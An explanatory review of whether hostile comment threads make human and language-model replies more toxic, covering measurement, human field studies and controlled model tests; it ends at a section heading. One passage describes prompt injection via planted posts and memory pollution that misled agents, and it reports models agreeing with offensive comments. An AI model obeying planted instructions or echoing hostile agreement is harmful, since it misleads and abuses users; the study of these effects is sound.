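# How Toxicity Spreads from Conversation Threads into Language Model Replies

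## What counts as toxicity spreading from a thread into a reply?

Language models now write replies in public comment threads. Software first gives the model the earlier comments, and in many threads some of those are insulting or hateful. Researchers have asked whether that hostility makes the model's reply more hostile, and what the people running the model can do about it. The answers depend heavily on what counts as a toxic reply and on what the model would have written if the same thread had been civil.

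### What a model reads before it replies

To generate text, a language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The context is everything in that sequence before the reply begins. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* similarly defines it as the set of tokens given to the model when it generates text.

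*Just Say No* (Baheti, Sap and colleagues, 2021) shows this arrangement in its simplest form. The study used GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, to generate replies to 2,000 Reddit threads. Each prompt began with one line announcing a conversation between several people on Reddit, followed by the comments in order, each with a user label. GPT-3 then predicted the next turn. When the comments were abusive, the abuse was part of the text that GPT-3 had to continue plausibly.

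Today's chat models are trained further to answer as assistants, but they still continue a context, and the thread is only part of it. The context begins with the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions about the product, the task and the tone. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes the user's message as a small part of what Claude receives, with memory and files making up much of the rest. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal AI agents, assembles the context. At each call to the model, the software joins the system prompt, the conversation so far, the output of tools (such as a fetched web page) and any files the agent has looked up. When the context grows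 too long, a summary replaces the older turns. The agent can also save notes to a file, which the software loads into later sessions. Markers separate the operator's text from a stranger's, but the model uses all of it to calculate the next token.

An agent here is a language model that reads, decides, and posts or acts with little human involvement. Some agents act only when asked. On the platform X, for example, anyone can mention @grok in a post to ask xAI's model Grok for a public answer. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million such posts in the last week of August 2025, and found that Grok replied to about 62% of requests over the following months. Many of these requests come out of arguments. Fact-checking made up 21.7% of the interactions and was more common deep in a thread, and users sometimes treated Grok as the judge of a dispute or as an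 opponent.

Other agents run on a timer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an OpenClaw agent takes part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The owner installs a file with instructions to add Moltbook to the agent's recurring tasks. Every 30 minutes, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it, checking the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. In the January 2026 version of OpenClaw that Zhang and colleagues tested, this background reading shared a session with the owner's conversation, so a hostile feed could still be in the context when the agent turned to something unrelated.

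### What a toxicity score measures

Toxicity here means rude, disrespectful or hateful language likely to make someone leave a discussion. This is close to the definition that much of the field adopted from Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*. The definition is loose. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) point out in *Redefining Toxicity* that people disagree even about whether "I don't like you" is toxic, and that the same words can be harmless in one setting and offensive in another.

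Researchers use classifiers because nobody can read millions of replies. People label a large set of comments as toxic or not, and a neural network learns from them to give new text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Perspective, a free online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, was the standard tool for years. It goes offline after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The most used open alternative is Detoxify, from the company Unitary. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) observe in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Detoxify inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity because it was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions.

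The score expresses how likely a text is to be judged toxic. Perspective's documentation, which a user quotes in Detoxify's GitHub repository, gives the example of "You are an idiot" scoring 0.8, meaning that 8 people in 10 would call it toxic. The score doesn't measure severity, so a classifier can give a mild insult a score near 1 and a middling score to a veiled threat that would frighten its target far more. Both tools have a separate label for severe toxicity, which appears in Unitary's list of Detoxify's outputs. Researchers still sometimes confuse likelihood with severity. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026), for example, describes a Perspective score of 1 as "maximally toxic".

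Reading a score of 0.8 as "8 in 10" usually overstates the chance that a comment in a real thread is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection in which half the comments were toxic, a much higher share than in most real threads. If a score of 0.8 were exactly right for that collection, it would represent evidence of 4 to 1 in favour of "toxic". In a forum where one comment in 20 is toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 19. The evidence raises them to 4 to 19, so the chance that the comment is toxic is about 17%. The score still ranks texts by the classifier's confidence, which is enough for many comparisons, but it doesn't measure the percentage of readers who would be offended.

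A threshold turns the score into a yes or no. Coral, a comment system for news sites, warned commenters when their comments scored above a threshold, and sent the comment to a moderator if a revised version still scored too high. A higher threshold flags fewer innocent comments but misses more hostile ones. There is no correct setting, and studies differ widely. An answer in the Detoxify repository suggests 0.7 as a starting point, and many researchers use 0.5. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used 0.1 on 142,808 chatbot conversations that users had shared publicly, so a reply scoring 0.3 counts as toxic there but not in most other studies. Results also depend on the classifier. In *ShareChat*, Detoxify flagged 1.6% of the chatbots' turns and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 3.2%, and the two tools disagreed about which company's chatbot was the most toxic.

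Scores for the same text can also change over time. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every change, and Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which re-scoring a well-known benchmark reduced the number of prompts above the threshold by 49%. Toxicity rates from different years are therefore hard to compare, even when the studies used the same tool.

### Four things a "toxic reply" can be

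Imagine a thread in which someone calls a group of immigrants vermin, and a model replies.

A language model might reply that calling people "vermin" is unacceptable. Such a reply is an echo, meaning that it scores as toxic because it repeats or quotes hostile words from the thread. Classifiers such as Perspective and Detoxify receive the reply without the thread, so they have little context beyond the word itself. Hartmann and colleagues list speech against hate among the content that Perspective tends to mislabel.

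The model might instead write, "Fair point, I've noticed the same thing." Read without its thread, the sentence is pleasant and will score close to zero for toxicity, although most readers would find it worse than the echo. Baheti and colleagues call such replies contextually offensive, and to find them they had crowd workers label each reply's stance toward the earlier comments. Most offensive model replies in their 2021 data were directly offensive, but this sort of agreement was common enough to matter. It is also hard to label. How well the workers agreed with each other on stance reached only 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the researchers had to combine five workers' labels per thread.

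The model might also insult someone in its own words. Most people picture this when they hear that a chatbot has turned toxic, and toxicity scores handle this case best.

Some hostility would have appeared whatever the thread said. Some models are occasionally rude even in a thread about gardening, so a fresh insult under a hateful comment may be one that would have appeared without it. Readers can see quotation, agreement and insult in a single reply, but they can't tell from that reply alone whether the thread caused the hostility.

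### Contagion as a difference

Contagion is the increase in toxic replies that a hostile thread causes, compared with a neutral version of the same thread. The standard way to measure it is a paired comparison, in which researchers run the same conversation twice and change only whether one participant is hostile.

In an invented example with 100 threads, 2 of the model's replies to the neutral versions score above the threshold, compared with 9 of its replies to the hostile versions. Five of those 9 replies only quote the thread.

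| Replies above the threshold (invented numbers) | Neutral version | Hostile version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only quotes the thread | 0 | 5 | +5 |
| Hostile in the model's own words | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| All | 2 | 9 | +7 |

Replies to hostile threads are toxic more often by 7 percentage points, but by only 2 points when quotations are excluded, so most of the rise comes from quoting. The overall toxicity rate for these replies, 9%, also includes a separate 2 points that the model would have produced even if the threads had not been hostile.

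If the concern is what the model posts, the quotations should count, because the hostile thread caused them and a quoted slur still appears in the post. But they are poor evidence that the model has taken on the thread's hostility, so a careful study reports the figures with and without them. The figure without quotations is also less reliable. Suppose the two threads that drew an insult in the neutral version drew one in the hostile version too. Then only two threads changed, both for the worse, and two changes would go in the same direction by chance half the time. With quotations included, seven threads changed in the same direction, which would happen by chance about once in 64 tries. The classifier never flagged polite agreement, so it doesn't appear in the table and could have risen by any amount.

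Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, apply the same idea to whole conversations among agents. The first agent to answer a post receives a system prompt telling it to be either hostile or constructive. Everything else stays fixed, including the other agents' neutral instructions and the random draws that select their words. For a starting post $s$, the effect is

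$$\Delta\mu(s) = \mu\big(G^{\text{toxic}}(s)\big) - \mu\big(G^{\text{neutral}}(s)\big)$$

where $G$ is the conversation that grows from the post and $\mu$ is the average Detoxify score of its messages. The average leaves out the first agent's own messages, since those are hostile by design and would inflate the result.

The average toxicity score can rise without any change in the number of replies above a threshold. If every reply moved from 0.05 to 0.15, $\Delta\mu$ would be 0.10, but there would still be no replies above 0.5. The formula also doesn't separate echoes from new insults, since both raise the average. The "neutral" agent here is constructive, so part of any difference may come from politeness in the neutral condition rather than rudeness in the other. Every paired study has to choose a baseline, because deleting the insult, rewording it and replacing it with a helpful comment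 produce three different ones.

Without pairing, we can't tell what caused a toxic reply. Yan and colleagues found that on all five chatbot services they studied, conversations with more toxic user messages also had more toxic model messages, with rank correlations between 0.45 and 0.66 on Detoxify scores. Contagion could produce this pattern, but so could users asking for insulting jokes, models quoting their users, or users growing angry after a rude answer. The researchers averaged each side's scores over the whole conversation, so the correlations don't show which side became toxic first.

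### Training data and planted instructions

A model can also be hostile because of the text it learned from. Training changes the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its predictions, and those changes persist whatever thread it reads next. For example, DialoGPT, a small dialogue model from 2020, was trained on Reddit data from which its makers had removed threads with offensive phrases. Baheti and colleagues later found that it still gave offensive replies to 179 of 2,000 threads, but only 3.35% of those replies contained profanity, against 39.59% of GPT-3's offensive replies. The two models differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to the filtering.

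An effect of context ends when every copy of the text has left the context, including replies that quote it and summaries or saved notes that carry its framing. Wang and colleagues call all this material outside the model's parameters "state", and give the example of a summary that records a "heated" discussion without repeating any rude words. In a paired comparison, hostility from training also appears in replies to the neutral thread. So does hostility from the system prompt, which xAI partly blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, as Simon Willison noted. Training and context do interact, because training also shapes how readily a model matches the tone and style of its context.

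Hostile tone also differs from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model inside ordinary content. A polite comment that asks any AI reading it to insult the next person would score near zero for toxicity but might still produce an abusive reply. A stream of insults contains no commands, so a filter that searches for commands will let it through. Content can influence an agent even without instructions. Zhang and colleagues misled OpenClaw agents in up to 61% of cases by planting false claims in ordinary-looking posts that contained no instructions. Those posts were misinformation, not abuse, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of hostility. When a comment contains both an insult and an instruction, a fair test of contagion has to use a neutral version that removes only the insult and keeps the instruction.

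## Do toxic comments cause people to write toxic replies?

Yes, though the effect is probably smaller than it looks from reading a comment section. In experiments, people who are shown more hostile comments write more of them. Larger studies of real threads mostly show that toxic comments cluster, which would happen even if people didn't influence each other.

### A quiz, an article and three comments

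*Anyone Can Become a Troll* (Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 667 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, took a quiz and then joined an online discussion. They had five minutes to answer 15 questions. About half got an easy quiz and the rest got a hard one, with scrambled words such as DEANYON instead of PAPHY. The software then compared each person's score with a fixed "average" of eight. People with the easy quiz got 11.2 answers right on average, so most learned that they had done well. People with the hard quiz averaged 1.9, and a questionnaire confirmed that they were angrier, tenser and more tired afterwards.

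Next, everyone read a short article arguing that women should vote for Hillary Clinton over Bernie Sanders in the 2016 Democratic primaries, and had to post at least one comment under it. Three comments were already there. For some people these were ordinary disagreement, and for others they were troll comments, one of which called Clinton a liar and a "Wall Street sellout". The researchers ran eight separate copies of the discussion for each combination of quiz and comments, so that one unusually nasty participant couldn't skew the results for that combination.

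Two experts, one of them an author of the study, labelled the 791 resulting posts without knowing which condition each came from. They counted a post as trolling if it was offensive, irrelevant or likely to provoke an angry response, whatever the writer intended. This definition is broader than toxicity and included, for example, an off-topic prediction that Ted Cruz would become president. Its breadth helps explain why a third of the posts were labelled as trolling even in the mildest condition.

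| Share of posts labelled as trolling | Ordinary first comments | Troll first comments |
|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz (good mood) | 35% | 47% |
| Hard quiz (bad mood) | 49% | 68% |

To test whether these gaps could be chance, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which works with odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). The coefficient for troll comments was 0.52. Because the model has a separate term for troll comments and bad mood together, 0.52 describes people in a good mood. Raising $e$ to that power gives the odds ratio:

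$$e^{0.52} \approx 1.7$$

Troll comments therefore multiplied the odds of trolling by about 1.7, but the share of troll posts rose by only about a third, from 35% to 47%. The standard error of the odds estimate implies a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 2.6, so the effect could be tiny or quite large. Troll comments seem to have had a larger effect on people in a bad mood (a rise of 19 points instead of 12), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

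Random assignment makes this study valuable. Everyone read the same article and had to comment, so neither a heated topic nor a self-selected crowd can explain the result. The troll comments differed from the ordinary ones in argument as well as tone, so the comparison doesn't isolate hostility. A second measure suggests that the effect wasn't all off-topic posts. Among people in a good mood, the share of negative words in their posts rose from 1.1% to 2.3% after troll comments, though some of those words may have been copied from what they had read. *The Distorting Prism of Social Media* (Kim, Guess and colleagues, 2021) also found contagion in a survey experiment.

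### Flagged posts on CNN.com

Cheng and colleagues then looked for the same effect in real discussions, using 16.5 million comments posted on CNN.com from December 2012 to August 2013. Disqus, the company that hosted the comments, provided the data. The researchers counted a post as trolling if readers had flagged it for abuse. Readers flagged 3.5% of posts, and about a quarter of the flagged posts came from people with no flags in earlier discussions, so habitual trolls were not responsible for all of the trolling.

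The researchers first compared pairs of discussions in which readers had flagged the opening post of only one. The two discussions in each pair had similar topics and lengths and began on the same day of the week. The researchers left out posts by the opening poster, everyone who replied in that poster's branch, and anyone with a record of flagged or deleted posts. Readers flagged 3.1% of the remaining posts when the opening post was flagged, compared with 1.7% when it was not. When the first three posts were all flagged, the figure was 7.1%.

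They also counted flags within each branch, meaning a top-level comment and the replies below it. When someone new to a branch wrote the fifth post, the chance that readers would flag it was 2% if none of the first four posts had been flagged, 7% if one had and 49% if all four had. When exactly one of the first four had been flagged, the fifth was more likely to be flagged if that post was the fourth than if it was the first.

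### How clusters form without contagion

A climb similar to the one from 2% to 49% would appear even on a site where comments had no effect on each other. The climb therefore doesn't establish that each extra troll post makes the next person behave worse, though it looks like a dose-response curve. Suppose that nine in ten threads on a site are calm, and 2% of their comments are toxic. The rest are about contentious topics, and 20% of their comments are toxic.

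| Toxic comments among the first four | Chance that the fifth is toxic (invented site, no contagion) |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| One | 9% |
| All four | 20% |

The earlier comments predict whether the fifth will be toxic because they show whether the thread is calm or heated. A calm thread almost never produces four toxic comments in a row, so a thread with four is almost certainly heated.

Threads differ in the people they attract as well as in topic, and some attract people who would be rude anywhere. Kim and colleagues found that frequent commenters on Facebook had more polarised opinions and were more likely to use toxic language, even when researchers asked them for a comment, so the people in a comment section aren't a fair sample of the people reading it. One person can also create a cluster of toxic comments by posting five insults.

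Cheng and colleagues dealt with part of this. They left out people with earlier flags, which removes many repeat offenders. They also compared branches under the same article and still found more flags in those that began with a flagged comment (9.6% against 5.9%). But branches under one article can be about different subjects. A comment that brings abortion into a discussion of the economy may attract both a flag and hostile replies because of its subject, even if it is polite. Flags are also an imperfect measure, because a reader who comes to report one post may report nearby posts too.

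The effect of the flagged posts' order is better evidence of contagion than the more striking 49%. On the invented site, each thread keeps the same rate of toxic comments throughout, so it makes no difference whether the single toxic comment came first or fourth. A thread that becomes more toxic halfway through could still produce the CNN pattern without contagion, but that is a much narrower objection.

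The same caution applies to the study's prediction model. Using only the previous few posts in a discussion, the model scored 0.74 at ranking posts by how likely they were to be flagged, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.66 using only the writer's history. Cheng and colleagues took this as a sign that trolling depends more on the situation than on the person. That may be right, but previous posts also reflect the topic and the people taking part, so the model's accuracy can't all be attributed to contagion.

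### Scores that include the comment itself

Some studies have a more basic problem. Shankaran and Sharma (2024), in *Analyzing Toxicity in Deep Conversations*, collected the top 100 posts from each of eight Reddit communities that tolerate profanity, with over a million comments. They treated each discussion as a tree and asked whether toxic comments grow toxic branches. To measure this they defined a comment's "toxic accumulation":

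$$TA(i) = \frac{T(i) + \sum_j TA(j)}{n_i + 1}$$

Here $T(i)$ is the comment's own toxicity score, $n_i$ is its number of direct replies, and the sum adds up the toxic accumulation of those replies. Across the seven communities in the main analysis, the correlation between a comment's toxicity and its toxic accumulation was 0.64. Shankaran and Sharma concluded that toxic comments strongly influence what follows.

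This comparison is flawed because $T(i)$ appears on both sides. If a comment has one reply, and that reply has none of its own, the comment's toxic accumulation is the average of the two scores. Even if those scores are unrelated and vary by the same amount, the comment's score correlates with the average at $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. Under the same assumptions, the correlation is 0.58 for a comment with two such replies and 0.82 for the first comment in a chain of three. So 0.64 is about what we'd expect if Reddit commenters had no influence on one another.

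The researchers excluded comments with no replies, because toxicity and toxic accumulation are identical for those comments and including them raised the correlation to 0.9. The two measures still overlap for every other comment. A fair test would correlate each comment's score with the scores of its replies alone, though it would still leave the problem of heated threads. A separate analysis avoids the overlap by comparing each comment's toxicity with the scores of up to five comments above it. The comment immediately above mattered most, which fits the order effect on CNN.com, although two people trading insults would produce the same result.

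In *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets*, Salehabadi, Groggel and colleagues (2021) studied 85,389 Twitter conversations from April 2020 and report that a toxic opening tweet leads to a more toxic conversation. Their measure has the same overlap, because a conversation's toxicity score is the share of its tweets that are toxic, including the opening tweet. They calculated the score only for conversations with at least one toxic tweet. About 81% of all the conversations consisted of one tweet and one reply. When a conversation of that length has a score, a civil opening always gives one half, since the reply must be the toxic tweet, while a toxic opening gives one half or one. In these conversations, toxic openings therefore cannot score lower than civil ones, however people reply.

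In *Twitter Users' Behavioral Response to Toxic Replies*, Aleksandric, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2022) examined 79,799 conversations and found that people whose tweets drew toxic replies were more likely to post toxic replies of their own than people whose tweets didn't. The analysis adjusted for how visible, active and identifiable each account was, but it couldn't adjust for how provocative the original tweet was. People who post to start a fight tend to both receive insults and return them. The researchers also counted the original poster's toxic replies over the whole conversation, so a poster who insulted someone first could be counted as having responded to an insult.

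### Strangers in the same team

One way to avoid these problems is to find something that changes how much hostility people meet for reasons unrelated to them. Online games provide this because software often puts strangers on the same team. *Uncovering the Viral Nature of Toxicity in Competitive Online Video Games* (Morrier, Mahmassani and Alvarez, 2024) used voice-chat data from Call of Duty: Warzone, a shooting game published by Activision, where Mahmassani works. Moderation software flagged toxic speech during September and October 2023. When the game paired two strangers, a player's average chance of being flagged in a match was 0.10%.

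Even with strangers, a simple comparison would be misleading, because both players might be swearing at the same opponent. Each player may also provoke the other, and a correlation doesn't separate the two effects.

The researchers' answer was an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes the teammate's behaviour but has no other route to the player. They used how often the teammate had been toxic in matches with other people. The calculation works in two steps, which are easiest to follow with the paired strangers:

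1. A teammate whose rate of toxic speech elsewhere was 10 percentage points higher was about 2 points more likely to be toxic in this match.
2. The published estimates imply that the same 10 points made the player about 0.06 points more likely to be toxic.

Dividing 0.06 by 2 gives an effect of about 2.9 percentage points from a teammate actually being toxic. Across all the sets of matches Morrier and colleagues analysed, the effect of having only toxic teammates ranged from 2.91 to 7.57 points, or 26 to 30 times the average rate. Those multiples are large because the average rate is so low. After a stranger made a toxic comment, a player still had about a 97% chance of saying nothing that the software flagged.

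The method assumes that a teammate's habits affect the player only through the teammate's toxic speech, and no test can establish that. People who abuse strangers may also play selfishly or quit early, and their teammates may be swearing about that. Shared triggers and mutual influence should inflate a simple comparison, yet for paired strangers the simple comparison gave a smaller effect (1.85 points) than this method did. The software probably missed some toxic speech, which would shrink the simple estimate and might explain part of the gap.

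A follow-up covered 56 million player records from another Call of Duty game. Morrier, Mahmassani and Alvarez (2025), in *How do the effects of toxicity in competitive online video games vary*, used only matches from before the current one to measure other players' habits. That closes a loophole in the earlier design, where a player's outburst could change how the teammate behaved in later matches and so leak into the measure. The effect depended heavily on who was being toxic:

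| Source of the toxic speech | Rise in the player's chance of toxic speech |
|---|---|
| Teammate from outside the player's own group | 1.6 to 2.1 points |
| Opponent, when the player's team won | 5.5 points |
| Opponent, when the player's team lost | 13.8 points |
| Friend in the player's own group | 60 to 69 points |

The figure for friends seems too high to be due to influence alone. Friends who team up to trash-talk each other may account for much of it. The figure for opponents after a loss suggests retaliation, which matters for public threads because people may respond differently to insults aimed at them than to insults aimed at someone else. A teammate from outside the group is perhaps the closest match to a stranger commenting higher up a thread, and the effect for those teammates was about 2 points. Morrier and colleagues caution that results from voice chat in a shooting game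 may not carry over to social networks and forums.

### Taking the toxic posts away

The strongest field evidence comes from *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, in which Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube to install a browser extension. For two weeks, the extension only recorded what they saw and wrote. For the next six weeks, it kept recording, and for a randomly chosen group it also hid every post and comment with a Detoxify score above 0.3. The platforms kept serving this group the same mix of content, but the extension hid about 7% of it, which lowered the average toxicity of what these users saw by 73%.

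The users' own posts also became less toxic, although the extension did not alter them. Their average toxicity score fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. The absolute changes are small, 0.011 and 0.019 on the 0-to-1 scale, because most posts already score close to zero. There was no significant effect on YouTube. The researchers suggest that people go there to watch videos, which may weaken the link between reading comments and writing them. The YouTube result is also very imprecise because it rests on 1,341 days of posting, compared with 8,962 for Twitter, so an effect as large as the others can't be ruled out.

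At face value, removing about three quarters of the visible toxicity reduced the toxicity people wrote by about a quarter. Exposure matters, but most of what makes people rude online seems to come from other sources or to last longer than six weeks. The true effect of exposure could be larger, because the extension didn't work on phones and participants did only about 60% of their Facebook and Twitter reading on a desktop computer.

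This effect differs somewhat from the contagion that a paired comparison would measure. People can't reply to posts they never saw, so part of the fall in toxicity may come from their missing arguments they would otherwise have joined. The researchers also measured toxicity only on days when a user posted, and hiding posts could have changed which days those were. The result is still useful in practice because it shows what happens when toxic posts are hidden.

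Another possible objection is that hiding posts of any kind might disrupt people's feeds enough to change their behaviour. In a later experiment, reported in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) added a group for whom the extension hid random posts. Random hiding had no effect on mental health, whereas hiding toxic posts made it slightly worse, apparently because people felt lonelier. This comparison measured mood rather than writing, so it makes general disruption a less likely explanation for the earlier result without ruling it out.

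In *Discussion Quality Diffuses in the Digital Public Square*, Berry and Taylor (2017) changed only the order of comments on large public Facebook pages, choosing at random between newest first and sorting by other users' reactions. Sorting by reactions showed people better comments, and people then wrote better comments themselves, including those whose earlier comments had been poor. This supports the idea that people follow the standard they see, but the study measured overall comment quality and gives no figure for toxicity.

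### Why most threads don't spiral

*Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues, 2024) examined about 500 million comments from eight platforms over 34 years, from Usenet to Twitter. Longer conversations were more toxic on the whole. But toxicity didn't necessarily increase as a conversation went on, though one might expect it to if hostility spreads. Nor did it always drive people away.

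This is good evidence against the picture of one insult dooming a thread. It is compatible with contagion, though, because an effect can be real and still die out. Suppose each toxic comment causes $R$ further toxic comments on average, and each of those causes $R$ more. One original insult then leads to a total of

$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

toxic comments, as long as $R$ is below 1. On CNN.com, one flagged post among the first four went with a rise of 5 points in the chance that the fifth had a flag. If all of that were contagion, and a toxic comment had the same effect on each of the next four comments, $R$ would be 0.2 and every insult would lead to a total of 1.25. Contagion would then add a quarter to the toxicity of a site without any thread spiralling out of control. Shankaran and Sharma similarly found that toxicity on Reddit usually faded within two or three levels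 of replies.

People can also choose whether to take part, and toxicity can make them less or more likely to do so. Aleksandric and colleagues found that about 31% of Twitter users who received toxic replies ignored them. In the second Call of Duty study, players who heard toxic speech from opponents took 24 to 61 hours longer to start their next match, when the average wait was about four hours. Yet hiding toxic posts reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 9%. In a separate survey experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that people who saw more toxic posts were 6 percentage points more likely to open the comments. A hostile comment therefore changes who replies as well as how they reply, and the field studies measure both effects together. Everyone in the quiz experiment had to comment, as does an agent that answers every mention, so that experiment is the closest human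 counterpart to a test of a language model.

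## How far does hostile text in the prompt change a model's reply in controlled tests?

The effect of hostile text depends mostly on the kind of model and what the prompt asks for. The language models of 2020 and 2021 continued whatever text they received and wrote far more toxic text after a toxic opening. Assistant models mostly stay polite when another speaker is abusive, and much of the text scored as toxic in their replies is quoted. They can still write hostile replies when the prompt asks for imitation or shows hostile replies as examples.

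### Finishing a toxic sentence

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), the standard early test, took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half and had five language models continue from the first half. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens per sentence. The researchers counted how often at least one of the 25 scored 0.5 or more on Perspective.

| Model | After a toxic first half | After a non-toxic first half |
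|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-2 | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-3 | 87% | 50% |
| CTRL | 85% | 50% |
| CTRL, set to write like Wikipedia | 82% | 44% |

These percentages are high partly because each model had 25 tries. Suppose that GPT-3 had the same chance $p$ of a toxic continuation on every try after every toxic prompt. Then

$$1 - (1-p)^{25} = 0.87$$

and $p$ is about 8%. The same calculation gives about 3% after a non-toxic prompt. Prompts actually differ, which means the true averages are at least this high, but the published measure can't show how much higher. An agent posts one reply to a comment, not 25, so the rate per reply is the one that matters for a public thread.

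The toxic and non-toxic half-sentences came from different sentences about different things, so this wasn't a paired comparison, and some topics lead to harsh language however the sentence begins. Still, results from the Wikipedia version of CTRL suggest that the prompt had a strong effect. With no prompt, that model wrote much milder text than the others, but after a toxic half-sentence its text was nearly as toxic as theirs.

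Gehman and colleagues also tried two ways to make GPT-2 less toxic. Further training on non-toxic web pages lowered the figure for toxic prompts from 88% to 59% and the figure for non-toxic prompts from 48% to 23%. Blocking a list of swear words and slurs lowered them only to 81% and 43%, so most of the toxicity didn't depend on the listed words. With either method, the gap between toxic and non-toxic prompts was still more than 35 points.

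*GLaM* (2021), which introduced a Google language model, compared the model's continuations with the original human-written second halves of the sentences. The toxicity of the model's text closely followed that of the prompt, but the toxicity of the human text did not. Part of this difference arises because Gehman and colleagues chose equal numbers of sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, using the score of the whole sentence. If a high-scoring sentence had a mild first half, the toxic part was almost certainly in the second. The two human-written halves therefore differ more in toxicity than they would in ordinary writing.

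### Agreeing with an offensive comment

In 2021, Baheti and colleagues used Reddit threads as prompts instead of half-sentences. Half of their 2,000 threads were a random sample, and the other half ended with a comment that a classifier rated as probably offensive. Crowd workers labeled the stance of both the human comments and the replies by DialoGPT and GPT-3 as agree, disagree or neutral. A reply counted as agreeing if at least two of five workers labeled it that way.

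Both models agreed with offensive comments almost twice as often as with safe ones. People agreed with 42% of offensive comments and 13% of safe ones, an even larger gap. Baheti and colleagues suggest that Reddit users rarely answer an offensive comment unless they agree with it. That can't directly explain the models' gap, because the models had to answer every thread. But DialoGPT learned from Reddit threads in which people had chosen which comments to answer, so it could have picked up the pattern without anything like a preference for offensive views. Offensive comments may also be more opinionated, and an opinion gives a reply more to agree with than, say, a question about when a match starts.

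The researchers then trained DialoGPT further to try to reduce the problem. Classifiers labelled millions of Reddit replies as safe or offensive and as agreeing or neutral. One version trained only on replies that were safe and neutral. Another trained on labelled replies of all kinds, so that the researchers could ask it for "safe" and "neutral" replies. Two people judged the results on 250 threads that ended with an offensive comment. They also judged Blender, a Facebook chatbot that had extra training on polite conversations.

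| Model | Agreed with the last comment | Offensive reply |
|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 21.2% | 26.0% |
| DialoGPT, trained on safe and neutral replies | 17.2% | 18.4% |
| DialoGPT, with labels | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| Blender | 26.0% | 13.6% |

Baheti and colleagues report a best result of 19% less agreement and 29% fewer offensive replies. In a sample of 250, that means 10 fewer agreeing replies, which could easily be chance, and 19 fewer offensive ones, which is somewhat less likely to be chance.

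Blender was the least offensive model and also the one that agreed most, often with openings like "I know right?" DialoGPT showed a similar pattern when the researchers trained it on safe replies without also requiring neutral ones. On 500 offensive threads, the share of its replies that a classifier marked offensive fell from 30% to 16%, while the share marked as agreeing rose from 14% to 18%. Training a model to be pleasant can make it more likely to agree with the previous comment, even an offensive one. Most of the later studies rely on toxicity scores, which wouldn't reveal this.

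### Assistants under steady abuse

In *The Toxicity Echo Effect*, Takács tested six open assistant models with 3 billion to 47 billion parameters, all released in 2024 or earlier. Each held dialogues of up to 12 rounds with a copy of Mistral-7B instructed to write toxic messages. On Detoxify, 98.1% of Mistral-7B's messages scored above 0.5, compared with 1.7% of the assistant models' replies (68 of 4,050).

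The 68 toxic replies came from 31 dialogues, and in 30 of those the replies repeated word pairs from the abusive partner. One shared pair is weak evidence of echoing, since "you are" would count, but the average overlap was about 51 pairs, and the published examples clearly show the assistant repeating insults in replies meant to calm things down. In one, it listed the insults it had received and answered each calmly. In another, it quoted an insult and suggested a politer way to make the same complaint.

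Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. One passage has "68 dialogues" with toxic replies where it should have 68 messages. The paper also reports 400 test dialogues, though its percentages imply 50 per model (nine flagged dialogues are listed as 18%, for example), or 300 in total. But 300 dialogues of at most 12 rounds couldn't contain 4,050 replies. Depending on which total is right, between 8% and 10% of dialogues contained a toxic reply.

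Takács also ran 450 dialogues with neutral prompts but doesn't report a separate toxicity rate for them, so the amount of contagion is unknown. It can't be large, because even if the same models wrote no toxic replies in the neutral dialogues, the increase would be 1.7 percentage points, and most of that would come from quotation.

Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2025), in *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems*, found the same resistance in groups. They ran discussions among copies of a single Llama, Mistral or Qwen model with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The discussions began with real comments from Reddit debates that had turned hostile. Each participant had a 30% chance of being told to act as a troll, and the others had to work out from the comments who the trolls were.

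The trolls wrote toxic comments. When the other participants were given basic instructions to behave like a person in an online discussion, they did not become more toxic, however many trolls were present. Tsirmpas and colleagues attribute this to safety training.

Two features of the design make this a milder test than a long public thread would be. Each participant saw only the last three comments, so hostility couldn't build up in the context. The same model also wrote both sides, and the researchers note that Qwen-32B seemed unable to produce toxic speech, so its trolls can't have put much pressure on the other participants.

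### Instructions to join in, and people to imitate

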